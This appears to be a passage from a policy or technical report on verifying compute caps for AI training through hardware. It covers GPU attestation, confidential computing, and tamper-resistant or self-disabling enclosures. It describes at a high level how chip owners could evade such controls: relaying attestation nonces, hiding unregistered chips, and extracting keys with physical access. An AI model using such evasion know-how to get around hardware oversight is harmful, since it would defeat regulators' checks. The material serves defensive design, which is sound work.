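Attestation begins in the factory, where Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each GPU. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. Nvidia also issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device.

Each time the chip powers on, it performs a measured boot. Each piece of start-up code hashes the next piece before running it and stores the hash where later code cannot change it. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* gives an example from BlueField-3, a network processor, in which one hash covers the hardware configuration and the first firmware that can be changed after manufacture, and another covers the firmware that runs from then on.

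Secure boot rejects code without a valid signature, while measured boot records a hash of the code that loaded. The development driver that removed the mining limit from the RTX 3060 passed the signature check. Measured boot would have recorded a hash that matched no approved release, so anyone comparing hashes could have noticed.

The remaining steps, listed below, take place when the regulator asks for a report. They apply to the regulator the order that a user on Nvidia's developer forum described for Hopper, the generation of chips that includes the H100, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

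1. The regulator generates a nonce and sends it to the server that holds the chip.
2. The server's driver passes the request to a management processor on the GPU, which signs a report containing the nonce and the hashes from the measured boot.
3. The server returns the report with the GPU's certificate.
4. The regulator checks the certificate chain. A higher certificate vouches for the GPU's certificate, and so on up to Nvidia's root certificate, which the regulator obtained beforehand. It also checks whether Nvidia has revoked any of them.
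5. The regulator uses the public key in the GPU's certificate to check the signature on the report, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
6. The regulator compares the hashes with reference values, the known hashes of approved firmware.

Without the nonce, an owner could record one good report while the chip ran version 12 and send the same recording every month afterwards.

Nvidia publishes reference values in signed files. The wiki of the IETF, the body that writes internet standards, lists entries for GPU drivers, GPU start-up firmware, network cards and switches. A regulator would need its own shorter list containing only the versions with the cap, because Nvidia's list would include both version 11 and version 12, which are both genuine Nvidia firmware.

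The regulator would also need a reason to believe that version 12 contains the cap, because a hash identifies a file but doesn't show what the file does. Someone the regulator trusts could examine the source code, compile it and check that the hash matches. Otherwise, the regulator has to take Nvidia's word. The forum user, who had worked out the whole sequence, was still asking what one of the measurements covered.

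Revocation lets Nvidia withdraw its support for a key or a version after release. Nvidia's *API Documentation* describes the company's live service for checking device certificates. Verifiers can leave the nonce out of these queries, but then they risk accepting an old "not revoked" answer. The fields in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include the certificate's expiry date, revocation status and reason for any revocation, and whether the nonce in the answer matched.

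Firmware versions can be revoked in the same way. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that a revoked driver or start-up firmware is no longer usable and that users must switch to another version. If engineers found a flaw in version 12's counter, revoking that version would make every chip still running it fail the check. The chips could still compute unless a licence or some other control depended on the result.

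### What a passing result establishes

If every check passes, the regulator can conclude only that something with access to a private key that Nvidia certified, and has not revoked, signed a report after the regulator sent its nonce. According to that report, the chip loaded version 12 when it last started.

Only the signature in an attestation report has to be recent. A chip that started in March and responds to a request in October produces a new signature on the hashes recorded in March.

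A certificate issued at the factory cannot include the chip's later owner or address, so the attestation result doesn't show who holds the chip or where it is. It may not even show which chip responded, because a server could forward the nonce to a compliant chip elsewhere. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two Nvidia engineers, listed this kind of relay and the substitution of components among the problems they had encountered. To verify location, a regulator needs separate evidence, such as timed challenges.

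Nor does the result show that the chip's measurements are true. Firmware with an inaccurate counter still has the correct hash.

The largest gap in attestation is that it misses any chip that never responds. If an owner registers 100,000 chips that all pass and keeps another 10,000 running version 11 in a different building, the regulator sees a pass rate of 100%, while the unregistered chips can reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats finding such chips as a separate task with two parts: accounting for all use of known data centres, and establishing that nobody has hidden ones. Attestation can help with known data centres if inspectors have counted the chips and require a response from each, but it is almost no help in finding hidden data centres.

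### Loaded code and running code

Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. This is enough to show that nobody replaced the code before it loaded. But if a flaw in that code lets someone take control of the chip an hour later, the stored hashes stay the same, so the next report also passes.

Checking more often helps only a little. A daily check shows that the chip's last start used version 12, but it can miss a restart into different code between two checks. Rollback protection makes this evasion harder, as would a restart counter that the owner could not alter.

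Some researchers are trying to collect evidence about a program while it runs. *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that runs the program in one TEE and a checker in another. The researchers map the paths the program can legitimately take and calculate how each would change the processor's performance counters, such as the number of instructions completed. When the program tries to communicate with the outside, the system pauses it and the checker looks for a legitimate path that fits the observed counts. If there is none, the system stops the program before it can send anything out.

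The prototype ran on a small four-core processor. It worked well on short or simple stretches of code, but its detection rate was low on long and complex ones. Adding measurement points shortens the stretches and improves detection but slows the program down.

A more basic problem for compute caps is that the method generally accepts any number of passes through a loop. That works for catching an intruder who diverts the program, but a training run is largely a loop, and the number of passes determines how much compute it uses. A run could use ten times its limit while staying on the permitted path.

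A signed running total would be more useful runtime evidence. Version 12 could report, for example, that its counter stands at 6×10^20 FLOP. The hashes from start-up would give the regulator reason to trust the code that produced the figure, and the figure would cover the computation done since then. This works only if the counter is accurate and nobody has taken over the firmware since it loaded.

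Establishing what the compute was used for is harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an open research problem because, even with verified system software, nobody has a reliable way to confirm which workload ran, or where its model and data were, if the owner is trying to disguise them. A cap on total operations can be enforced without this information, unlike a rule that treats training differently from serving users.

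### Past use and future use

A year of valid reports and signed totals is evidence that a chip kept to the cap during that year, but it doesn't force the owner to keep to it the next day. The owner can stop answering the regulator, and the chip will work as well as before.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish two kinds of adversary. A covert adversary breaks the rule only if it expects to escape notice, so a reliable record of past use can deter it. An overt adversary is willing to be seen breaking the rule, so preventing the violation requires a chip that stops working. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a tamper-evident enclosure enough to verify past use, but to guarantee that future use follows the rule, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator when someone tampers with it.

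Attestation can contribute to prevention if licence renewal depends on it, but its effect depends heavily on how long each licence lasts. With a one-day licence, 10,000 chips could perform about 3.5×10^23 FLOP after their owner stopped cooperating, or 3.5% of a 10^25 FLOP training run. With a 30-day licence, they could finish the entire run.

Short licences also increase the harm from an ordinary outage. Intel's Trust Authority service checks an Intel processor's report itself but forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia's verification service. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's returns an error instead of an attestation result, and a long delay can cause the nonce to expire. If a regulator used such a service for one-day licences, an outage longer than a day could halt every compliant chip. The regulator would need a second verifier or a grace period, but a grace period would also give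 a defiant owner more time.

### Confidential computing on Nvidia GPUs

Most of today's attestation technology comes from confidential computing, in which a customer rents a server but wants to hide its model and data from the company that operates it. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create a confidential virtual machine, a TEE large enough to hold a whole operating system. Nvidia's confidential mode extends the protected area to the GPU. The customer checks the attestation reports from the processor and GPU, and only then sends the key that decrypts its model.

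That last step lets the customer enforce the check, because a machine that fails it never receives the model. An owner subject to a compute cap already has the model, so it loses nothing by failing an attestation unless a regulator acts on the failure.

The number of GPUs the protected area can include has changed quickly. On Hopper, Nvidia's first software releases allowed one GPU per confidential virtual machine. A later mode called Protected PCIe allowed several, but *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) reports that it encrypted traffic only over PCIe, not over the faster NVLink connections between GPUs. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that Nvidia did not yet support efficient confidential computing across several servers.

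Blackwell, the next generation, added encryption on NVLink. Nvidia says its B200 and B300 systems support confidential computing on up to eight GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a B300 server in which the operator can divide eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight for different customers. In their tests, two customers had two GPUs each, and each customer could see only its own GPUs. But for its confidential containers, a way of packaging applications, Nvidia requires every GPU on a server to belong to the same virtual machine.

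Yin and Wang also found that a customer can verify the state of the virtual machine, the GPUs and the visible connections between them, but not the program that configured the NVLink switches or the routing tables that determine where traffic can go. The server's operator controls both. This is a problem for a cap on the number of connected chips, because a regulator would want to check the routing tables.

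The Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia launched in January 2026, puts 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that it would offer confidential computing across the whole rack. Nvidia has since announced that racks are running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists eleven cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, though they may not have switched it on for every customer.

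Nvidia now claims to support multi-node attestation. In June 2026 Nertney and Gilson announced a talk on the company's "multi-node solution" and on the difficulty of attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as a single system. There is little outside evidence to confirm the claim. Yin and Wang tested several machines separately and did not cover the network between servers.

Rack-level attestation is still far from covering a full training cluster. The 10,000 chips in the running example would fill 1,250 eight-GPU servers or 139 NVL72 racks. A regulator would have to combine 139 rack-level results and find some other way to establish which racks worked together. Adding up operations across chips, as the guarantee-processor designs propose, would still be a separate task.

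On 21 October 2026 Nvidia introduced another option, Confidential Bare Metal. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) describes it as a way for developers of leading models to run sensitive work on dedicated servers owned by other companies. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing company, notes that Confidential Bare Metal will cover existing Grace Blackwell systems, but that customers must build and secure the operating system and other software themselves. A verifier therefore has more code to identify and approve, and that code may differ between customers.

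### Costs and side effects of confidential mode

A regulator that wanted attestation from every chip might require owners to leave confidential mode on. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the slowdown by running the same work with the mode on and off on a server with eight B200s. Well-configured systems that served users lost about 1–3% of their throughput. Training lost 10–13%, all of it from encrypting communication between GPUs.

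At that rate, the 29-day run would take 32 or 33 days, assuming the slowdown stayed the same across many servers, which was not measured. Petrie and Aarne roughly guessed that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level support. The measured training slowdown is well above the 5% figure for regulation.

Badly configured software can make the slowdown worse. Asad and Grunseid saw losses of 30–40% in some standard set-ups. Yin and Wang measured losses of 13–27% in several tests on a B300, although the GPU's own arithmetic ran at almost full speed. The delay came from moving data between the processor and the GPU, and changing one scheduling setting recovered more than half of the loss in their main test. Most of their figures come from single runs. Both pairs work for companies in the confidential-computing business,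 and neither study tested whether the protection holds against an attacker.

Confidential mode can also hinder monitoring. Asad and Grunseid found that Nvidia's profiling tool turns off its GPU tracing in this mode to avoid leaking protected data. Petrie and Aarne noted that the mode blocks other manufacturers' devices from reading the GPU's memory directly, which would include a guarantee processor in a spare PCIe slot. A counter inside the GPU's own firmware need not face either restriction, which is an argument for putting the meter there, even though outside auditors find proprietary firmware harder to examine than a dedicated device.

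### Who checks the evidence

In the IETF's model of attestation, an endorser vouches for the device's key, a reference-value provider supplies the approved hashes, a verifier checks the report, and a relying party decides what to do with the result. For its own GPUs, Nvidia is the endorser and the reference-value provider, and often the verifier too. This may be convenient for a regulator that trusts Nvidia, but a government that suspects Nvidia of working with a rival state would depend on Nvidia for nearly all of its evidence.

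Such a government could run its own verifier, but this takes continual work. Each kind of TEE produces evidence in its own format, so the verifier needs separate code for each. Cloud providers add their own formats. The open-source verifier Trustee treats Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP as four platforms, because evidence from each comes in a different format on Microsoft's Azure. The code has to read data that an attacker may have written, and a bug in the part for one platform can compromise the checks for all of them.

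*TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each device supply or identify the program for checking its own evidence. The verifier runs this program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps faults from spreading to the rest of the system, and then compares the results with its own policy.

To guard against a dishonest prover, the verifier records the program's hash and, where available, who signed it. A regulator could accept only programs that it had examined or that came from a signer it trusted. If an owner supplied a different program, the hash would be different.

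Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built working versions for Intel and AMD processors and for two kinds of software evidence. The AMD version added less than 3 milliseconds of delay with hardware-accelerated cryptography. They did not demonstrate the approach on GPUs, but it would suit a regulator that had to check accelerators from several manufacturers. It makes evidence easier to read but does not make the device more trustworthy, and it assumes that nobody can make the TEE sign a false report.

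### When the owner has physical access

That assumption is weakest when the owner can work on the server with tools. Intel restated in its security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that attacks using a device placed on the connection to memory are out of scope. AMD takes the same view of attacks that require physical access. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* reported that in October 2025 academics showed they could obtain attestation keys from Intel's and AMD's latest TEEs with inexpensive equipment and physical access. This also undermined the GPU attestation that relied on them.

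Excluding physical attacks is defensible for cloud computing, because customers mainly fear hackers and dishonest administrators working remotely, and a cloud company that let people tamper with its servers would risk its business. Under a compute cap, however, that exclusion leaves out the case a regulator has most reason to worry about. The party with the strongest reason to cheat owns the building, can take a server out of use for months, and may have a government's budget.

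The finding concerned keys in the processors' TEEs, not the key that Nvidia fuses into each GPU. It therefore matters most for software records of a training run, which the processor's TEE has to attest. A cap in GPU firmware may be less exposed because it is reported under the GPU's own key, but the regulator still has to ask how well the GPU protects that key from an owner with tools.

The damage from one stolen key depends partly on what the verifier checks. If the regulator checks only that a report comes from some genuine device, someone with one stolen key could sign reports for any number of machines, which would make the theft a class break. If the regulator keeps a register with one key for each installed chip, a stolen key works for only one chip, and an owner who wanted to free 10,000 chips would need 10,000 keys.

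### Remedies and whether they exist

Nvidia's verification service can already check processor and GPU reports together, as can Intel's Trust Authority with Nvidia's help. A joint check stops an owner from presenting a sound GPU while hiding an unapproved virtual machine. But two valid reports don't prove that the components are in the same server, and the processor's report may be forged if someone has stolen its key. Nertney and Gilson describe binding separate components into one trusted system as unfinished work. Nvidia's rack-level attestation for Vera Rubin is an attempt to do this.

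Stronger memory protection would address the cause by keeping keys safe even from someone who attaches equipment to the memory. Intel offers no such fix in its notice. As long as processor makers treat these attacks as out of scope, a regulator has no promise of protection from them.

Both keys and firmware versions can be revoked, but somebody first has to discover the theft. Copying a key leaves the original in place, and reports signed with either copy pass the same checks. A register helps here too, since the same key appearing in two places would be a warning.

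If the regulator suspected a class break, in which one flaw exposes the keys of all 100,000 chips, it could either have every key revoked or keep accepting reports that might be forged. Revocation would make every compliant owner fail attestation along with the cheats. Nvidia fuses the key into the GPU at manufacture, so a firmware update could not simply replace it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that insecure chips may have to be replaced.

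Tying chips to inspected sites is so far only a proposal. When an owner installed a chip, inspectors would register its public key, note its position and secure the server. The regulator would then accept reports only from registered keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a similar arrangement for the computers that analyse evidence, which would be small clusters that both sides can physically secure. It lists these clusters among the things that still have to be built.

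Registration at a site would tell inspectors which server to examine for signs of opening, but it would not make a key harder to extract. Inspectors would also have to visit frequently. In the running example, an owner with 10,000 freed chips needs only 29 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so an annual visit could come eleven months too late.

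## Enclosures that resist, record or react to tampering

An owner who can reach a chip's circuits may be able to copy its signing key or alter its counter, and attestation might not reveal either. A secure enclosure is a physical barrier that keeps tools away from the circuits or reveals their use. For decades, manufacturers have put such barriers around hardware security modules (HSMs), the cards and boxes in which banks and other businesses keep cryptographic keys. AI servers are harder to enclose because they produce far more heat and often break down.

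### Resistance, evidence and response

Tamper resistance makes interference difficult, for instance by burying a circuit in hard epoxy. Tamper evidence makes interference leave a lasting trace that an inspector can find. Tamper response makes the device react by itself, usually by erasing its keys, so the device needs sensors to detect interference.

A material can resist tampering without providing evidence of it. Entrust's manual *Physical Security* describes a small hardware security module whose circuits are set in epoxy. The epoxy would also count as tamper-evident if anyone could inspect it, but it is inside a sealed case, so the seal has to provide the evidence.

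Tamper evidence is enough to verify how a chip was used in the past, but guaranteeing how it will be used requires an enclosure that reacts to tampering. The protection a compute cap needs therefore depends on the adversary.

| Adversary | Is a lasting trace enough? | Response needed |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who cheats in secret | Yes, if someone inspects in time | None |
| Owner who openly breaks an agreement | No | Permanent disablement of the chip |
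| Thief after a model's weights | No | Erasure of keys and data |

Petrie and Aarne expect that a company cheating in secret would involve only a few trusted employees, because anyone who knew might become a whistleblower. It would also have to limit itself to a few devices it could plausibly report as lost. A state could assign hundreds of specialists to a covert effort, but it would still have to leave no trace for inspectors to find.

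A trace of tampering only has to last until the next inspection. If inspectors find the enclosure intact, they can rely on the totals the chip has signed since their last visit, as long as its firmware and measurements were sound. If they find the enclosure broken, they discard those totals and treat the owner as a suspect.

If a state openly leaves a treaty, the other parties learn nothing new from broken enclosures. Petrie and Aarne think the state could put thousands of experts to work on removing the controls. The chip therefore has to become useless before those experts succeed.

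Someone who steals a trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) is usually an outsider or a rogue employee, and needs to open only one device. By the time an inspector finds signs of tampering, the thief has the weights. Erasing the keys that decrypt the weights when tampering is detected prevents the theft, and need not destroy the chip. But key erasure does little against an owner who openly breaks a compute cap, because the owner can train a new model on the same chip without the old keys.

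This difference affects what companies are likely to build. Petrie and Aarne expect commercial demand to improve tamper resistance, because AI developers want to protect their weights. But that demand gives companies no reason to build a chip that destroys itself when its owner opens it.

### How an enclosure senses intrusion

The usual sensor is a mesh, a fine conductor that runs back and forth through the walls of the enclosure. A circuit inside continually measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance (its ability to store charge). Drilling through the conductor changes the resistance sharply. Capacitance can also change when someone moves or deforms the conductor without cutting it.

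Radio signals can monitor the whole interior of an enclosure, whereas a mesh monitors only the surface it covers. A transmitter inside the enclosure sends a signal, which reflects off every surface before it reaches a receiver, and the device compares the received signal with a stored pattern. A probe that enters the enclosure changes the reflections. Petrie and Aarne caution that the prototype they cite had been tested only with metal probes.

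When Staat and colleagues proposed the anti-tamper radio in 2022, they assumed that attackers could not predict how their tampering would affect the signal. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) disputes this, because a determined attacker might build or simulate a copy of the enclosure and practise on it. The paper explores adding a surface that can change how radio waves reflect inside the box, which would make practice on a copy less useful. The objection is serious for compute caps, because an owner with 10,000 identical servers already has plenty of copies to practise on.

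Other sensors detect conditions that might make a circuit malfunction or reveal data. Petrie and Aarne list radiation, laser light, abnormal voltage, temperature and the rate of temperature change. They suggest spreading sensors through the enclosure and letting each one trigger the response independently, so that disabling a single sensor would not prevent the response.

In *flexHEG*, a talk on the guarantee-processor scheme, Davidad proposes adding generators of ultrasonic and electromagnetic noise to hide any signals that leak out. He argues from physics that designers should be able to list every route by which information could escape, because every volume has a bounding surface and signals weaken with distance. He is more cautious about practice, and considers protection against physical attack "less clearly possible" than software without exploitable bugs, which he thinks is clearly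 achievable.

### Batteries and fingerprints in the wall

Active sensors react within milliseconds, but they need a battery to keep working when the server is unplugged. Otherwise an attacker could switch the server off, open it undetected and switch it on again. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed a design in which losing battery power also triggers the tamper response. This prevents an attacker from disabling the sensors by draining the battery, but a battery that fails in a warehouse would also destroy an untouched chip.

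A physically unclonable function (PUF) can remove the need for the battery. A PUF is a circuit or structure whose random manufacturing variation yields a key that is hard to copy. An enclosure PUF derives this key from the enclosure's wall, roughly as follows.

1. After closing the enclosure, the device measures small electrical differences between parts of the mesh. No two meshes are exactly alike.
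2. It turns these measurements into a secret key, encrypts its other secrets with that key, and then deletes the key.
3. At each power-on it measures the mesh again, corrects for small errors and derives the same key.
4. If someone has drilled through the wall, the measurements differ too much. The device derives the wrong key and cannot decrypt its secrets.

An attacker who opens the box while it is off therefore damages the wall and destroys the key. But recovering a key from the wall can take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, which may be too slow to stop an attack on a running device. The key must also pass through ordinary circuits whenever the device uses it, and someone who can already reach those circuits might read it there. Designers can reduce this risk by placing the circuits where nobody can reach them without damaging the PUF.

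Active sensors protect the device while it runs, and a physical unclonable function (PUF) protects it in storage or during shipping. The active sensors matter more for an accelerator that runs almost continuously.

Both have to tolerate harmless changes. Petrie and colleagues note that GPUs can reach high temperatures, which may shift the sensors' calibration. If the tolerance is too narrow, heat from heavy use registers as an attack, but widening it too far may let a small hole go undetected.

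### What the device does next

The mildest response to tampering is to lock the device. According to Thales' *Tamper Protection*, Luna HSMs lock after a tamper event until the appropriate authority clears the event or someone resets the device. Locking suits false alarms, because a technician can examine the unit and return it to service, but it is a poor defence against an owner who has the unit open on a bench and may be able to undo the lock.

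Erasing the signing key goes further, because it stops the chip from producing valid attestation reports. Petrie and Aarne add that other parties need to know about the tampering. They suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, and that someone investigate any device that stops sending it. If the regulator renewed licences only for chips that still signed reports, a chip without its key would also run out of allowance. But the licence check is a circuit or a piece of firmware, which someone inside the enclosure may be able to bypass.

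That leaves permanent disablement, for which Petrie and Aarne describe three methods:

- Capacitors charge during normal operation and discharge into critical parts of the chip when the sensors detect tampering. The accelerator's die needs no changes, so this method suits retrofits.
- Antifuses are tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through the chip and make its circuits stop working once they close. This has to be part of the chip's design from the start.
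- Nanothermite is a reactive material that burns very hot. A small electrical pulse would ignite it on the surface of the chip. This is the most experimental method, and it could create a safety hazard in a building full of servers.

The 2024 proposal favours one-time memory such as antifuses, provided nobody finds a cheap way to reverse them on many chips. It lists that possibility as something still to investigate.

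Disabling a chip through a PUF is vulnerable to a firmware leak. The device could use the PUF's key to decrypt firmware that the accelerator needs to run, so breaking the wall would leave the chip without working firmware. But the firmware is the same on every chip. Petrie and Aarne point out that one rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak an unencrypted copy, which a sophisticated owner could then use on every chip it opened. Antifuses avoid this problem because leaked firmware would not repair the hardware they disable.

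A self-destruct mechanism also creates a new risk for owners, because a rival state that could trigger it remotely could destroy a country's AI infrastructure without sending anyone into a data centre. The 2025 version of the proposal by Petrie and colleagues therefore keeps tamper detection and response entirely separate from the guarantee processor, which accepts updates from outside. Owners would still want to examine the tamper detection and response circuits themselves before installing 100,000 of them.

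### What certification shows

The main standard for this kind of protection is FIPS 140-3, which the US and Canadian governments use to certify cryptographic modules. It has four levels, each with its own physical requirements.

| Level | Main physical requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality components |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings, and a casing that hides the circuits |
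| 3 | A strong casing or hard coating, with erasure of keys if someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, immediate erasure of keys, and protection against abnormal temperature and voltage |

Level 4 comes closest to what a compute cap needs, but it is designed to protect secrets. A module can meet it by erasing its keys while its processor keeps working. Level 4 therefore directly addresses the threat from a thief, but only partly addresses the threat from an owner who openly breaks an agreement.

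In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four products that reached Level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and none was an AI accelerator. That count may be out of date, because the American standards agency NIST had scheduled certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, to leave its active list in September 2026.

An accredited laboratory tests a module against the requirements of the level its maker has applied for. Testers may open covers, try to penetrate the casing and take the module outside its normal temperature range, then check for the required trace or erasure. A pass shows that the module withstood a defined set of tests. The testers do not spend years and a government's budget looking for new attacks, or estimate how much it would cost to defeat each of 10,000 units.

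The certificate also covers a defined boundary, which may be smaller than the product. Entrust's *Physical security of the nShield Connect* describes a box with a security seal, switches under its lid and baffles behind its vents. The outer casing responds to tampering, but the FIPS 140-2 Level 3 boundary is an internal module. A regulator who read only "Level 3" on a data sheet might assume that the certificate covered the whole box. The same mistake would be serious for a guarantee processor, because a certificate for the processor alone would not cover its connection to the accelerator.

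Outside the laboratory, the evidence is encouraging but limited. Petrie and Aarne report no public break of the current IBM and Private Machines devices. Researchers extracted keys from an older IBM model, but through a weakness in its software rather than its casing. The makers publish little about their defences, as is common in hardware security. This secrecy is a bigger problem for a government that suspects IBM of helping a rival state than for a bank that trusts IBM.

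Experts have become less optimistic that enclosures can resist state attackers. In a 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues called it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, though they found the cost per device hard to estimate. For a compute cap, that cost matters more than whether an attack is possible, because an owner has to defeat thousands of enclosures to gain much.

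### Getting the heat out

An H100 gives off about 700 watts of heat, and Nvidia's later B200 up to 1,200, from a package that fits in one hand. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that any enclosure has to let this heat out without weakening the security boundary, and that adapting existing designs may take substantial work.

One option is to run the wall between the chip and its cooler, so that the heat flows through it. The temperature difference across the wall is

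ΔT = q × L ÷ k

where q is the heat flow per square metre, L is the thickness of the wall and k is the thermal conductivity of the material. Petrie and colleagues worked out an example with 700 watts, a die of 820 square millimetres and a copper wall 2 centimetres thick. The difference comes to about 42 °C, so the die would run at 62 °C if the outside of the wall were at 20 °C.

The result is tolerable, but a die of the same size that produced 1,200 watts would need a difference of 73 °C. The B200 would need a smaller difference because it spreads its heat over two dies. A thinner wall would also reduce the difference, to only about 4 °C for 2 millimetres of copper.

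The sensor mesh inside the wall is a harder problem because it needs electrical insulation, and ordinary plastic conducts heat roughly 2,000 times worse than copper. By the same formula, a plastic film a tenth of a millimetre thick would need a temperature difference of more than 400 °C across it to carry 700 watts. A mesh between the chip and its cooler would therefore need a much thinner insulating layer or one that conducts heat unusually well.

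The alternative is to enclose the cooler as well and carry the heat out with air or liquid. Air cooling needs openings, which might let a tool in. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path to the inside. A radio sensor could check that nobody had altered the foam's shape.

Denser systems such as Nvidia's NVL72 rack already use liquid cooling. The pipes could pass through the enclosure wall behind a similar barrier. Or coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside, through a heat exchanger built into the wall. This leaves no opening that leads to the chips, but any pump or joint in the inner loop would be another part technicians can't reach.

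None of these designs appears to violate any physical limit. Petrie and colleagues thought engineers could probably adapt enclosures to the heat, but noted that specific designs still needed thermal calculations.

### Repairs and false alarms

For security, nobody should be able to open an enclosure once the manufacturer has closed it, but technicians often open AI servers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each accelerator has a 5% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others. The chance that an enclosure contains a failed accelerator within the year is then 5% if it holds one accelerator, 34% if it holds an eight-GPU server, and over 97% if it holds a 72-GPU rack.

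Operators could seal in spare accelerators and leave dead ones in place. At the assumed failure rate, about 13 of the 72 accelerators would be dead after four years. Petrie and Aarne compare this approach to solid-state drives, which contain spare memory for the same reason. They expect it to work better in the NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in Google's clusters, where each chip passes data to its neighbours and a dead one disrupts the routes around it. If each enclosure held only one accelerator, technicians could instead replace the whole unit, as they do today.

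Sensors will also raise false alarms. If each of 100,000 chips has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, about 100 will have one each year. Technicians would have to inspect those chips if the alarm locks them recoverably, and the owner would lose them if it disables them permanently. That loss is small compared with the 5,000 chips that would fail anyway at the rate assumed above.

Redundant sensors make the target harder to meet. If any one of an enclosure's ten sensors can trigger the response, each can misfire only about once in 10,000 years if the enclosure's false-trigger rate is to stay at 0.1% a year.

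The average also assumes that false alarms are independent. A cooling failure could heat every enclosure in a hall at once, and if high temperature alone disabled the chips, the owner might lose thousands of them. A designer could reduce this risk by varying the response with the signal, so that an unusual temperature might only lock the chip, while a cut mesh would destroy it.

With evidence-only enclosures, an owner can hide real tampering among false alarms. If false alarms averaged 100 a year, the number would vary by chance between about 80 and 120, so ten deliberate breaches would not stand out. This hardly matters for a compute cap, because ten freed chips would need about 79 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the concern is theft of model weights, even one unexplained alarm may be too many.

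### Chip, board, rack or building

Engineers can put the boundary around a single chip, a circuit board, a rack or an entire building. A larger boundary is quicker to deploy because it depends less on the details of the accelerator, but each breach frees more chips from the compute cap.

| Boundary | Enclosures for 10,000 accelerators | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 10,000 | Protection starts early in the supply chain | Needs the chip designer; heat must cross the wall |
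| Board with one accelerator | 10,000 | Technicians can replace a whole unit | Little space for cooling and connections |
| Rack of 72 | 139 | Can follow standard rack dimensions | Parts inside will fail; large surface to protect |
| Building | 1 or a few | Walls, locks and cameras already exist | The owner usually controls the guards |

Suppose opening an enclosure without triggering it costs $50,000. An owner who wanted to free 10,000 accelerators would pay $500 million if each had its own enclosure, but about $7 million if each enclosure held a rack of 72. If half the attempts on single-accelerator enclosures destroyed the chip, the owner would also need 20,000 accelerators to get 10,000 working ones. To give the same protection, a rack's enclosure would have to cost about 72 times as much to defeat, although its larger surface gives an attacker more places to look for a weakness.

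The boundary also determines which traffic needs encryption. A rack-sized enclosure contains the fast NVLink connections between its GPUs, so only traffic leaving the rack needs encryption. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, NVLink traffic needs it too. If the boundary surrounds only the die, traffic between the die and memory must also be encrypted. Encrypting memory traffic takes the most computing power, so the smallest boundary reduces performance the most.

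An attacker needs advanced laboratory equipment to alter a circuit inside a chip. Petrie's proposed off-switch relies on this difficulty, since its thousands of security blocks are inside the chip. He suggests that the blocks could also keep a shared log in which each block attests to the operations it has allowed. The blocks would then provide evidence from inside the chip as well as control over it.

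Petrie and Aarne favour layered protection, in which a larger enclosure makes it harder to bring laboratory tools to the chip and the chip's own protection limits what an intruder can do. The layers multiply an attacker's work only if they fail for different reasons, because the same trick might defeat two enclosures with the same type of mesh.

### Prototypes and funded work

Engineers have built parts of these systems, but little published evidence shows a complete enclosure working on a leading AI accelerator. The flexHEG project included a proof of concept made from standard parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Its designers said it was not intended to meet all their security requirements. Forecasting AI Futures' *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a commentary from about early 2026, reports a successful demonstration in November 2024 and about $4 million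 from two philanthropic funders that month. It also says that no flexHEG projects were still active and that progress seemed to have stalled, because hardware security needs a lot of money and may not earn much.

Researchers have tested the anti-tamper radio, but not in a liquid-cooled AI rack. A 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, covered the limits of tamper-evident enclosures against adversaries with unlimited time to analyse and alter the hardware. A mechanism that destroys the chip could deny them that time, but only if the enclosure triggers it during every real attack and almost never otherwise.

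Two start-ups claim to be working on complete products. Forecasting AI Futures reports that Tamper Sec is developing physical defences that owners could add to existing high-performance servers, and that Earendil promises "instant, irreversible hardware destruction upon tampering attempts". It found little public information about how secure either system is. Until the companies publish independent tests, these descriptions show commercial interest but don't establish that the products resist tampering.

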